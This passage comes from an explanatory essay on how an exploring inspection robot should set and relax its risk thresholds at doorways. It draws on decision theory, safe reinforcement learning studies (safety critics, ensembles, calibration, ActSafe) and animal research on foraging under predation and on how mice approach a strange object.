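The two thresholds differ by a factor of almost eight, so the operator's stated preferences conflict. For a threshold based on how bad each error is to come out at 0.026%, a fall would have to be as bad as losing about 3,900 rooms, instead of 500. The operator may have left something out of the 500, such as weeks of delay while a replacement arrives. Or the operator may have chosen 5% because it sounded prudent, and would not give up thousands of rooms to save one robot. It is worth working out both thresholds before choosing one.

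Dividing the mission limit equally among doorways also keeps the robot out of rooms it could enter without exceeding that limit. Suppose 180 of the doorways carry a risk of 0.01% each and the other 20 carry 0.1%. The robot could enter all 200 with a total risk of about 3.7%, but a limit of 0.026% per doorway would exclude the 20 riskier rooms. A better plan starts with the doorways that offer the most mapping relative to their risk, much as in Gilliam and Fraser's rule, and stops when the total risk reaches 5%. The robot then has to track the risk it has taken and know roughly how many doorways lie ahead.

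### The average or the tail

Consider a gamble that pays +1 with 99% probability and −50 with 1% probability. Its mean is 0.49, so an operator who looks only at the average will take it. The CVaR over the worst tenth of cases includes the whole 1% chance of losing 50, plus another 9% in which the gamble pays 1:

$$\frac{0.01\times(-50)+0.09\times 1}{0.10}=-4.1$$

The result depends heavily on the fraction.

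| Worst fraction of cases | Average outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 |
| 50% | −0.02 |
| 10% | −4.1 |
| 5% | −9.2 |
| 1% | −50 |

For a single hazard like this one, using CVaR has the same effect as raising the cost assigned to the bad outcome. If the worst tenth of outcomes must average at least zero, the highest acceptable chance of harm is exactly a tenth of the threshold calculated from the error costs, or 0.02% instead of 0.2% at the robot's doorway. An operator who has already inflated the cost of a fall as a precaution and then uses CVaR is adding the same caution twice. CVaR is more useful when harms vary in size and the operator wants to give extra weight to the largest.

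The operator also has to decide whether to measure the tail over one doorway or a whole mission. If the robot took the gamble 200 times and could carry on after every loss, its average total would be 98, and the worst tenth of missions would average about −41. Multiplying the single-gamble tail average by 200 gives −820, because this assumes that every doorway is among the unlucky ones.

People seem to consider both the average outcome and the risk of ruin. *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (Korn and Bach, 2015) found that players' choices in a foraging game without a predator depended on both the expected outcome and the probability of starving. When the same researchers later added a predator, players relied partly on the immediate probability of meeting it and partly on the optimal policy, which accounts for every relevant variable. Activity in the front of the hippocampus and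 in the amygdala rose with the predator's probability, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex followed the optimal policy.

The first of these strategies resembles a trigger at each doorway, and the second a plan for the mission. People use a mixture of the two, but that isn't evidence that a robot should. A robot with a good map may be able to compute the plan. *Navigating the Landscape of Fear* computes such plans for animals, finding the best foraging routes given hunger, food and perceived danger. The method considers an escape path from every place the animal visits, which changes the best route even before a predator appears. Similarly, a doorway with space for the robot to reverse is worth more than one without, even if the estimated chance of a drop is the same.

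### How the right level moves

**Energy reserves.** Hunger is the best-documented influence on how much danger an animal accepts. In *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined 126 studies that changed what animals ate and measured their risk-taking. Poorly fed animals took about 26% more risk on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), and slightly more than twice as much when feeding under the threat of predation. Results varied widely between studies. The effect was also smaller and uncertain in studies whose data had to be requested from their authors, so the published record may overstate it.

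A hungry animal might take more risk for at least two reasons: it is closer to starving, and it has less future reproduction to lose. A rival hypothesis predicts that a well-fed animal will take more risk, because it may be better at escaping and so face less danger from the same behaviour. An engineer should account for this last effect in the estimate of danger rather than in the threshold, just as good brakes lower the estimate of a robot's chance of a fall.

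A low battery is the robot's equivalent of hunger. Suppose the battery is nearly flat, the only charger is behind a dark doorway, and recovering a stranded robot costs 20. Refusing the doorway now means a loss of 20 instead of zero, so the robot should enter if the risk of a fall is below 21/501, or about 4%. If running out of power were as bad as a fall, just as starving is as bad for an animal as being eaten, the robot would lose nothing by trying any doorway.

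Most operators would rather send the robot back to charge before it reaches that point. *Fatness and fitness* models an animal that forages when its reserves drop below a threshold and otherwise rests. Survival falls much faster when the threshold is too low than when it is too high, because the risk of starvation rises steeply as the threshold is lowered, while the risk of predation rises slowly as it is raised. An engineer who is unsure when the robot should turn back has a similar reason to choose the earlier point. The modelled animal also switches back and forth between foraging and resting when switching carries no risk. A robot with a single battery threshold could go back and forth to its charger in the same way, so it should charge well past the level at which it turned back.

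*Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002) summarises two predictions by Clark. Animals should avoid predators more as they build up assets that improve their reproductive prospects, but they should generally accept more danger later in the foraging season. For the robot, the corresponding variables are its payload, including any map stored on board, and the stage of its mission.

Suppose a robot faces 200 doorways, nearly all safe, each leading to a room worth 1 to map, and a fall ends the mission. At the first doorway, a fall would lose the robot, worth 500, and the chance to map the other 199 rooms, so the threshold is 1/700, or about 0.14%. If the robot transmits each room as it goes, the threshold rises to 1/501 by the last doorway because fewer rooms remain to be mapped. If it stores the map on board, the threshold stays at 1/700 because each new room adds as much to what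 a fall would destroy as it removes from the work ahead. A growing map is therefore a reason for more caution only if the remaining work doesn't shrink by as much.

Ecologists can use the food an animal leaves behind to estimate how heavily it weighs danger. They put out identical trays of food, often mixed with sand so that each further mouthful takes longer to find, and measure what remains when the animal has gone. In the model from *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection* (Brown, 1999), the amount left increases with how often the forager meets predators, how lethal they are, and how good its prospects are if it survives. The amount decreases as food becomes more valuable to the forager.

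*The Importance of Predation Risk and Missed Opportunity Costs* reports how much millet animals left behind when foraging in two litres of sand. Where danger differed between patches, they left an average of 0.94 g in the patch they used less and 0.66 g in the one they used more. This 0.28 g gap overstates the effect of danger, because one patch will usually end up emptier by chance or habit. The gap was 0.14 g in a uniformly safer setting and 0.18 g in a uniformly riskier one, though the 0.18 g gap was not clearly different from either of the others. For the robot, the equivalent of leftover millet would be the strip of floor it leaves unmapped beside a ledge. If the strip narrows when an operator raises the mapping reward, the robot is still accepting more risk for more reward.

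In *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, Lima and Bednekoff (1999) predict that animals should be most cautious when danger is brief and rare, because they can make up the lost feeding later. When danger is frequent or long-lasting, they have to feed in spite of it. Lima and Bednekoff also warn that experiments commonly expose animals living in safety to a short burst of danger, which probably overestimates how cautious they would be under constant threat. A level of caution taken from such an experiment would carry the same overestimate.

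The evidence is mixed. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto (2010), in *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior*, describe elk that were less vigilant where wolves were present more often, and two closely related crayfish, only one of which fitted the prediction. Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, raised snails for 28 days either in plain water or in water with chemical cues from crushed snails, which signal danger. He then counted how many crawled out of the water before and after he added more cues or plain water. The share out of the water rose from 6.9% to 12.5% among snails raised in plain water, but was 10.5% before and 10.3% after among those raised with the cues. However, the weaker response of the cue-raised snails was not specific to the danger cue, and all the snails had plenty of food, so the pressure supposed to drive the effect was missing.

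This pattern would be a bad default for a robot. The animal relaxes because it must eat, even though the danger is just as great when it is common. A robot is under similar pressure only if it has a deadline. If it needs six hours of mapping in a ten-hour shift and people crowd the corridors for one of those hours, it can wait. If they are there for eight hours, it must work among them for at least four or finish late. The operator can also extend the deadline, which isn't possible with an animal's hunger.

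### Who sets the costs

Brown's model includes the fitness of a surviving forager, roughly the number of offspring it can still expect to have, which has no equivalent in robots. Natural selection built the costs of error into animals, because they died if they fled too little and left fewer young if they fled too much. For a robot, people decide how much survival matters, so someone has to choose the 500.

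That person will rarely be sure how much a fall would lose. Suppose a fall is equally likely to lose the robot 100 rooms or 2,500, depending on which parts break. The threshold should be based on the average loss, 1,300 rooms, which gives about 0.08%. Averaging the thresholds for the two losses, about 1% and 0.04%, would instead give about 0.5%, which is more than six times too high.

The owner's estimate of the loss from a fall may also leave out harm to other people. A robot that falls down a lift shaft could hit a technician working at the bottom. The owner could include this harm in the estimate. If one fall in 20 injured someone, and an injury counted as a loss of 100,000 rooms, the average loss from a fall would rise from 500 rooms to 5,500 and the threshold would drop to about 0.018%. But the technician gets nothing from the map and has not agreed to the risk, and a valuable enough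 room would still outweigh the danger.

A separate limit on injuries avoids this, though people other than the owner should have a say in setting it. Suppose they accept one injury in 100,000 missions. If one fall in 20 causes an injury, the robot may fall in no more than one mission in 5,000. With 200 doorways per mission, that allows about a one-in-a-million chance of a fall at each doorway. The robot probably can't estimate a risk that small from camera images, so the operator would do better to put a barrier across the shaft or keep people out of it while the robot is running.

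## Measuring danger before committing to an action

A robot compares its estimate of danger with a threshold. If the estimate is ten times too low, a robot with a 0.2% threshold will go through doorways where the true chance of a fall is 2%. Engineers have ways to learn and test such estimates, and animals often improve an uncertain estimate by looking before they approach or leave.

### Learning to predict harm

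A safety critic is a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of future harm. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained one to estimate the chance that a policy will eventually fail. A simple classifier could learn whether the current step is harmful, but the robot needs a warning several steps before the edge. The critic provides one by learning from its own later predictions. In the form that Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use, the score of action *a* in state *s* is

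$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *c* is 1 if the action causes a fall and 0 if it doesn't, *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose driving over a certain sill causes a fall half the time. With enough examples, that action scores 0.5. If γ is 0.95, the step leading to the sill scores 0.475 and the step before it about 0.45, so steps earlier in the corridor also get higher danger scores.

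Because of the discount, the score is not quite a probability. A fall that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores only 0.36, so a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of error is doesn't apply directly to the score. Setting γ closer to 1 brings the score closer to a probability but makes learning slower and noisier. The score also depends on the policy the robot is expected to follow after the action. A sill that is safe at a crawl may be dangerous at full speed, so if the robot learns to drive faster, the critic's scores will be out of date until the critic has learned from the new behaviour.

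*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of catastrophic failure, and derives upper bounds on the probability of failure during training. Overestimating is sensible when data are scarce, but, like CVaR, it can duplicate caution the operator has already built into the threshold.

### Disagreement between models

An agent's estimate of a 1% chance of a fall at a doorway may be based on thousands of similar doorways or on none. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and would shrink with more data. Engineers often detect it with an ensemble, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The models give similar answers where data are plentiful but extrapolate in different ways where data are scarce. If five models all give a 1% chance of a fall, the estimate probably has some support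 in the data. If they give 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 4%, the average is still 1%, but the disagreement suggests that they were trained on too few similar doorways for the estimate to be reliable.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to stay within its cost limit under every sampled model. In two simulated tasks, a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it. On a real remote-controlled car, relying on the average estimate led to higher collision costs during training than applying the limit across the ensemble.

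Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If a polished black floor and an open shaft look alike to the camera, all five models may confidently give the same wrong answer.

Shithil and Liu use a single network instead of an ensemble. The network outputs a predicted risk and a measure of the evidence for it, and training penalises strong evidence for a wrong prediction. When they increased the training data from 10% to 100% of 200 recorded runs, the uncertainty fell, as it should. The network took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on a robot arm, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. The arm acted only ten times a second, so either was fast enough, and the inspection robot has much longer to decide at a doorway.

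### Checking the estimate

A risk estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check calibration, an engineer groups similar predictions and counts how often harm followed. If a simulated robot enters 2,000 doorways that its critic scored at about 1%, it should fall about 20 times if the critic is calibrated. Sixty falls would mean the risk is three times the estimate. The expected calibration error averages the gap between prediction and frequency over the groups, giving more weight to groups with more predictions.

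Shithil and Liu measured this error on a task in which the arm inserts a USB connector into a motherboard, and found 0.38 for the ensemble and 0.07 for their network. The ensemble was still good at ranking cases, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An engineer could therefore set a trigger on its scores by trial and error, as with the players' estimates of capture. Even their network's error is an average gap of seven percentage points, 35 times the robot's 0.2% threshold.

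A low average error is no guarantee when harm is rare. If one doorway in 1,000 leads to a fall, a critic that always predicts zero has a calibration error of only 0.001. The engineer has to test the low-risk predictions separately, and this takes many trials. If each trial carries an independent chance *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of harm-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below *p*:

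$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Risk to rule out, per doorway | Harm-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.026% | about 11,500 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

For the 0.1% limit, a single fall raises the number of trials required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A robot with half that fall rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a fall, so a robot that fails the test may still be safe enough. Shithil and Liu set their triggers using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. That may be enough for their triggers, which ended up at predicted risks between 0.44 and 0.65, but it would provide almost no information about a 0.1% hazard.

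The operator can save trials by measuring two parts of the risk separately. If at most 2% of the doorways that the robot judges safe have a drop behind them, and the robot falls at no more than 5% of the drops it meets, the risk of a fall is at most 0.1% per doorway. A person can check the first limit by inspecting about 150 of those doorways and finding no drop, without the robot entering any of them. Checking the second limit takes about 60 approaches to a real drop, on a safety tether, without a fall. Each check gives 95% confidence, so the confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%.

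### How exploration breaks calibration

These counts are useful only if the test doorways resemble the ones the robot will meet later. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculate upper and lower bounds on the chance of breaking a safety rule from sampled runs. They note that the gap between the bounds can widen when the agent explores too little or meets different states after training. Their guarantees depend on training runs being representative of later ones. They call this assumption trivial, but it isn't for an exploring robot, whose job is to go where it has not been. *SHAPO* (2026) also treats visits to poorly known states as inevitable early in training.

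Shithil and Liu tested how much accuracy their critics lost in unfamiliar conditions. They used three tasks: pulling the middle block out of a simulated stack, fitting a simulated nut onto a peg, and the USB task. They added distracting objects and new cable layouts to the USB task. The scores below cover the block and USB tasks. Each score is the average of the share of unsafe runs that a critic flagged and the share of safe runs that it passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

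| Critic | Blocks, familiar | Blocks, changed | USB, familiar | USB, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Shithil and Liu's network | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

All three critics got worse. They also got worse in the nut task, where the best score fell from 0.75 to 0.65. In the changed USB task, the best critic flagged only 57% of unsafe runs.

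The robot's own choices can also make the critic's risk estimates miscalibrated, even in a familiar building. Suppose 100 doorways each carry a 1% risk, and the critic estimates 1.1% for 90 of them and 0.1% for the other ten. The average estimate is correct, but with a trigger at 0.2%, the robot enters only the ten underestimated doorways, where the risk is ten times the estimate. The operator should therefore check calibration on the doorways the robot chooses to enter, and check again whenever the policy changes.

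### How rodents assess risk

Rats and mice sometimes approach only partway. In the stretched attend posture, the animal extends its head and shoulders towards something and then pulls back. *Ethological Evaluation of the Effects of Social Defeat Stress in Mice* describes this posture as common when an animal is unsure whether a threat is present or where the threat is. *Anxiolytic-like effects observed in rats exposed to the elevated zero-maze*, which used a ring-shaped version of the plus maze, counted a separate behaviour in which a rat puts only its head and forepaws out of a closed section and looks around.

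Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied these behaviours by exposing rodents to predators or their smell. In *The rat exposure test* (2004), a tunnel connects a mouse's home chamber to an area holding a live rat. Mice stretched towards the rat more than control mice did towards a toy rat, and they froze more and stayed at home longer. Mice also stretch in a new place when there is no predator. *An 8-cage imaging system for automated analyses of mouse behavior* reports that eight mice spent 19% of their first hour in a new cage in stretched postures, and 6% of the second.

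*Survival circuits and risk assessment* (McNaughton and Corr, 2018) argues that risk assessment starts when the tendencies to approach and withdraw are similar in strength and the threat is at an intermediate distance. An animal very close to a threat goes still, and when the threat is remote, assessment becomes part of planning. Ambiguity strongly triggers assessment, which should stop once the behaviour has become a habit. McNaughton and Corr doubt that worry counts as risk assessment, because it adds no information from the world or from memory. Similarly, a robot gains no new information by running the same camera image through the same critic again.

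Drugs that reduce anxiety can make an animal investigate a threat less or more. In *The effects of ethanol and diazepam on reactions to predatory odors*, Meyer, Blanchard and colleagues (1990) placed rats in an alley with the smell of a cat, which made them assess the risk by stretching and creeping forward with flattened backs. Diazepam, a benzodiazepine, reduced this risk assessment without reliably changing ordinary walking. In earlier experiments, the same doses had increased risk assessment in rats that had stopped moving. Meyer and colleagues explain both results by proposing that risk assessment peaks at moderate anxiety, so a very anxious rat stays still, a less anxious one investigates, and a calm one walks normally. Similarly, a robot that inspects fewer doorways may have become bolder, or it may be refusing more of them without inspecting them.

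Stickling and Rosenkranz (2024), in *Effects of repeated social stress on risk assessment behaviors*, found that rats repeatedly defeated by other rats stretched more before entering an open arm of the plus maze, and were less likely to enter after stretching. Diazepam countered the effects of stress on both stretching and exploration. But less stretching doesn't always mean less anxiety. In *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice*, the drug reduced stretching in a common laboratory strain but did not reliably increase the use of open arms, which suggests the mice were just drowsy.

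Looking and avoiding can also vary separately. *Altered explorative strategies and reactive coping style in the FSL rat model* studied a line of rats used as a model of depression. These rats stretched forward to look more than ordinary rats did, but they entered the exposed centre of an arena sooner and otherwise behaved much like ordinary rats in risky areas. A robot could have separate settings for how readily it looks and how readily it enters a risky area.

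### Exploring to reduce uncertainty

Some algorithms gather information before they pursue reward. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, describe one that starts with at least one policy known to be safe and learns a set of plausible models of how the world responds to actions. In simplified form, it chooses each exploratory policy by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\sigma(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f}\ J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

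Here σ is the models' uncertainty about an action's effects, and *J*_c(π, *f*) is the expected total cost of policy π if model *f* is correct. ActSafe therefore considers only policies that stay within the budget *d* under every plausible model, and picks the one whose actions have the most uncertain effects. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies qualify next time. After a set number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximising reward. The version for complex tasks cannot check every model, so it adds a penalty for ensemble disagreement to the cost at each step.

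Under its assumptions, ActSafe keeps expected cost within the budget in every episode with high probability. One assumption is that small changes in state or action have limited effects, which does not fit a sill well, because a few centimetres separate a safe stop from a fall. The guarantee also does not rule out a rare disaster, because expected cost is an average.

In their first test of ActSafe, As and colleagues ran it for ten episodes on two simulated balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost during exploration, whereas a version that planned with only the average model did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

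The next experiments used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with camera images as input. The safety limit was 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe broke the limit much less than the methods it was compared with, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm. However, every method first collected data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, during which safety did not count. The inspection robot could not do this beside a lift shaft, so it would need a simulator or recordings of a person driving.

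In another experiment, As and colleagues trained the agent in a simulator for 300,000 steps, then changed the motor gearing and floor damping to imitate a move to the real world. Without the allowance for model uncertainty and an optimiser designed to respect the constraint, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

Safety limits can even speed up exploration. In another cart-and-pole task, an algorithm that explored without them needed 1.25 million steps to find the best policy. ActSafe needed only a million, because it had a smaller area to explore.

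Unlike a rat, which stretches towards the possible threat, ActSafe explores wherever its models' predictions are uncertain, which for the robot might include how its wheels slip on carpet. Vignola and colleagues, from the same research group, let the agent pursue reward and make it explore further only when pursuing reward would yield too little information. On the pendulum task, their method found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. Their method still doesn't favour information about danger over other information.

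### When looking first pays

The value of looking first depends on what the robot would do without looking. Suppose again that a safe room is worth 1, a fall is worth −500, and entering a doorway with a drop always causes a fall. If looking always reveals whether there is a drop, it can stop the robot from entering and falling, or let it enter a safe room it would otherwise have refused.

| Chance of a drop | Best choice without looking | Value of a perfect look, in rooms |
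|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Enter | 0.05 |
| 0.2% | Either | 1.00 |
| 2% | Refuse | 0.98 |
| 50% | Refuse | 0.50 |
| 99% | Refuse | 0.01 |

Looking is most valuable at the threshold, where the robot has equal reason to enter and to refuse. This fits McNaughton and Corr's view that animals assess risk when approach and withdrawal are about equally strong. The value of looking falls slowly above the threshold, so if the robot gives up a tenth of a room's value to look, it should look at most of the doorways it would otherwise refuse.

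The robot also needs a safe place to look from. If leaning its camera over the sill carries a 0.1% chance of a fall, the expected damage from each look is equivalent to half a room. A rat avoids most of this risk by keeping its hind legs in the closed arm while it peeks, and a robot could do the same with a camera on a pole.

A look is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose one doorway in 50 has a drop, and the look misses one drop in ten but never mistakes a safe room for a drop. After an all-clear, the chance of a drop is 0.204%, just above the threshold of 1/501 (about 0.200%), so the robot should refuse to enter whatever the look shows. If the look misses only one drop in 20, an all-clear lowers the chance to 0.10% and the robot can enter. A second look could also lower the chance enough, but only if it can catch drops the first one missed, so the robot should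 change its viewing angle or use a different sensor.

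## Relaxing caution after safe encounters

When the robot looks through a doorway, it learns only about that doorway. If it passes through hundreds of similar doorways without falling, it has reason to lower its estimate of danger for all of them, but it has to enter some of them to get this evidence. Mice have a similar problem when a strange object appears in a familiar place. Some soon treat the object as safe and others never do, even though it never harms them.

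### Mice and a strange object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let mice explore an empty arena, 60 cm on each side, for two days. The researchers then taped a toy to the floor near one corner and gave each mouse 25 minutes a day with it for at least four days. They tracked the nose and tail on video and counted an approach whenever either came within 7 cm of the toy's centre.

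In the first ten minutes with the toy, all 26 mice approached it cautiously, keeping their noses closer to it than their tails throughout each visit. These cautious approaches became less frequent over time. Some mice began to let their tails come closer to the toy than their noses, but others never did. Akiti and colleagues treat this change as a sign that a mouse had stopped assessing the risk and started engaging with the toy. The differences between mice were stable across days. Time near the toy on the first day correlated at 0.87 with time near it on the second day and at 0.66 with time near it on the fourth.

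In a separate comparison, nine mice had already spent several half-hour sessions with the toy in their home cages, and nine had not. Both groups first approached it cautiously in the arena, but the mice that knew the toy soon exposed their tails. Finding an object in an unexpected place therefore seems enough to start risk assessment, while not knowing the object seems to delay engagement. If the robot finds a familiar type of doorway in an unexpected place, it might need to inspect it briefly but not remain especially cautious for long.

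The researchers also studied dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for its role in learning about reward. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, had found that dopamine cells projecting to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, responded strongly to new cues, while those projecting to the ventral striatum responded to a cue only after it had been paired with a reward.

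Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine cells that project to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice and gave 17 others a sham operation. The mice without these cells spent more time near the toy and exposed their tails more often. They still approached cautiously at first, although they made fewer cautious movements than the sham group in a finer analysis of posture.

In 15 mice, the researchers measured dopamine release in the same region. It rose around the moment the mouse was closest to the toy and turned back. Mice with stronger responses on the first day spent less time near the toy and took longer to expose their tails. But once a mouse had exposed its tail for the first time, its dopamine response was similar in cautious and confident approaches, so a burst of dopamine doesn't seem to simply trigger a retreat. Akiti and colleagues propose that the mouse learns from the burst how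 much threat to expect next time.

### A prediction that rises before it falls

Their model is model-free, meaning that the simulated mouse learns to predict threat without representing what might cause it. Let *P*(*t*) be the threat it predicts at point *t* of an approach. At each point, the mouse compares this prediction with the next one and learns from the difference:

$$\delta=\gamma P(t+1)-P(t)$$

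Here γ is a discount of 0.98. The strange object starts with a positive predicted threat, which the researchers call a shaping bonus, and every point before it starts at zero. When the mouse reaches the object, the threat it predicts jumps from zero to a positive number, so it learns to expect threat a little earlier on the next approach. But nothing bad happens, so the predicted threat at the object gradually falls to zero, and the predictions at earlier points then fall too. The predicted threat just before the object therefore rises over the first harmless visits and falls later.

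A safety critic also learns from its own predictions about later states, so it could behave in the same way. If an engineer initially gave unfamiliar doorways high danger scores, the robot might become more cautious farther back along the corridor during its first few harmless runs. The engineer could mistake this for a fault, when the critic was only spreading those high scores to earlier states.

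The simulated mouse compares its prediction, with a margin for uncertainty, to a fixed threshold. It engages when the whole range is below the threshold and keeps assessing the risk when the range includes the threshold. The mouse engages soon with a small shaping bonus and later with a larger one. A very large bonus raises the prediction so far above the threshold that the mouse avoids the object. It then has no more harmless visits to lower the prediction, so it keeps avoiding the object even though it is harmless.

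This explains how one mechanism could produce both bold and fearful mice, but it is only a demonstration, because Akiti and colleagues fixed the learning parameters without searching for the values that best fit the mice's behaviour. Their second model, in which the dopamine signal predicts how surprising the object will be, produced a similar range of behaviour. In the first model, uncertainty depends only on the number of visits, whatever happens during them. A robot should not copy that, because a near miss at the fiftieth doorway ought to increase its uncertainty about whether such doorways are safe.

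### Planning around an imagined predator

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of the same 26 mice. The simulated mouse plans ahead using explicit beliefs about danger and accounts for how those beliefs will change as it learns.

The mouse starts in a nest, which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can stay there, approach cautiously with its tail behind, or approach confidently with its tail exposed. At the object it can stay or retreat, and it has to go back after four steps. The arena contains no predator, but the mouse plans as if one might detect it at the object, in which case it would either escape or die. A confident approach provides more information about the object but makes escape less likely.

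The chance of detection rises during a visit, as if the predator were gradually noticing the mouse, and returns to its starting level when the mouse goes back to the nest. At step τ it is

$$h_{\tau}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j)$$

Each θ determines how much the danger rises at one step. The first θ is zero because that step is the approach itself. If the next three were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of detection would be 10% at the second step, 28% at the third and about 50% at the fourth.

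The mouse doesn't know the θs, so it represents its belief about each as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability. The curve's mean is the mouse's best guess, and its spread determines how easily experience changes that guess. Together, the starting curves are the mouse's hazard prior. When the mouse stays at the object and nothing happens, it lowers its estimates, but a two-step visit provides no evidence about the θs for the third and fourth steps.

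Curiosity gives the mouse a reason to approach. Shen and Dayan represent it as a pool of exploration reward that drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is in the nest. At first the pool is so full that the mouse sets out again after a single step in the nest. Later the mouse has to wait several steps before the expected information outweighs the danger.

The mouse chooses its plan by CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the mouse more averse to risk.

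### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups. Twelve "brave" mice switched from cautious to confident approaches, spent a lot of time at the toy for a while, and then settled into spending less. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident, but their time at the toy did not fall afterwards. Nine "timid" mice never exposed their tails and kept making cautious approaches, often less frequently as time went on. For some of the brave mice, the fall in time at the toy was not statistically reliable, but Shen and Dayan report that treating them as intermediate would have made little difference.

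The model reproduces when the mice moved from one phase to the next, how often they visited, and how long they stayed. It was fitted to averages within each phase, so it does not explain minute-to-minute variation.

In the model fits, brave mice start with a flexible prior and a low estimate of danger early in a visit. They stay for two steps, then three, then four. In one example, their estimated hazard is close to zero after ten visits. Timid mice start with a higher estimate and a less flexible prior. They leave early, so they collect little evidence about longer stays, and the evidence they do collect has barely changed their estimate after ten visits. By then their curiosity has also declined, so they visit less often and learn even more slowly.

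This account fits the timid mice better than complete avoidance does, because they kept returning to the toy. They avoided only the longer, more confident visits, so they never learned that those were safe too. A robot could get stuck in the same way if it kept approaching doorways but always turned back before going through.

### Two priors with the same average

Suppose the robot groups together doorways that look alike, and its hazard prior gives each a 1% chance of a fall at full speed. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each fall adds 1 to *a* and each safe pass adds 1 to *b*, so the prior works like a record of earlier passes. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) both have a mean of 1%, but the second works like a record ten times as long.

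| Safe passes | Estimate from Beta(1, 99) | Estimate from Beta(10, 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.91% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.71% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The robot needs 400 safe passes to bring its estimate down to the 0.2% threshold with the first prior, and 4,000 with the second. A fall on the first pass would also raise the estimate more with the first prior, to about 2%, compared with only 1.1% with the second. An engineer who specifies only a prior's average leaves out the number that determines how quickly the robot will relax its caution.

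A robot that refuses every doorway where it estimates the chance of a fall at more than 0.2% never makes the first pass, so its estimate stays at 1% under either prior, even if the true chance is one in a million. Each refusal is reasonable given that estimate, but it also keeps the robot from testing the estimate.

After 400 safe passes, an agent that started with a Beta(1, 99) prior estimates the hazard at 0.2% on average, but there is still a 37% chance that the true hazard is higher. The average is the right number for deciding whether to enter one more doorway. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.2% needs about 1,400 safe passes in total, compared with about 1,500 without relying on a prior.

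### Going slowly to collect evidence

Like the cautious mice, a robot could have a middle option between staying away and engaging fully. It might creep over the sill with most of its weight on the back wheels, so that if the floor is missing, its front end dips and its underside catches on the edge. Suppose this turns a fall with a penalty of 500 into a bump with a penalty of 5. If a safe room is worth 1, the risk threshold for a slow pass is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. A robot that estimates a 1% chance of a missing floor is far below that, so it can start collecting evidence immediately.

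Even if the hazard really is 1%, the losses from slow passes are tolerable. Over 400 doorways, the robot would on average bump about four times, for a total penalty of 20, and map about 396 rooms. At full speed, it would have a 98% chance of falling along the way.

Slow passes also take longer, which affects when the robot should speed up. Suppose the extra time reduces the value of a safe room from 1 to 0.7. The robot is now choosing between a fast pass and a slow one, instead of between a fast pass and a refusal. Going fast gains 0.3 if the doorway is safe and costs an extra 495 if it isn't, so the robot should speed up only when the chance of a fall is below

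$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+495}\approx 0.06\%$$

Starting from a Beta(1, 99) prior, a robot with a slow mode needs about 1,550 safe passes before it moves at full speed. If an engineer adds the slow mode but leaves the full-speed threshold at 0.2%, the robot will speed up after 400 passes, which is too soon.

Safe cautious visits must also provide evidence about the danger of confident ones. They do in Shen and Dayan's model, because the predator is equally likely to detect a cautious mouse and a confident one, and only the mouse's chance of escape differs.

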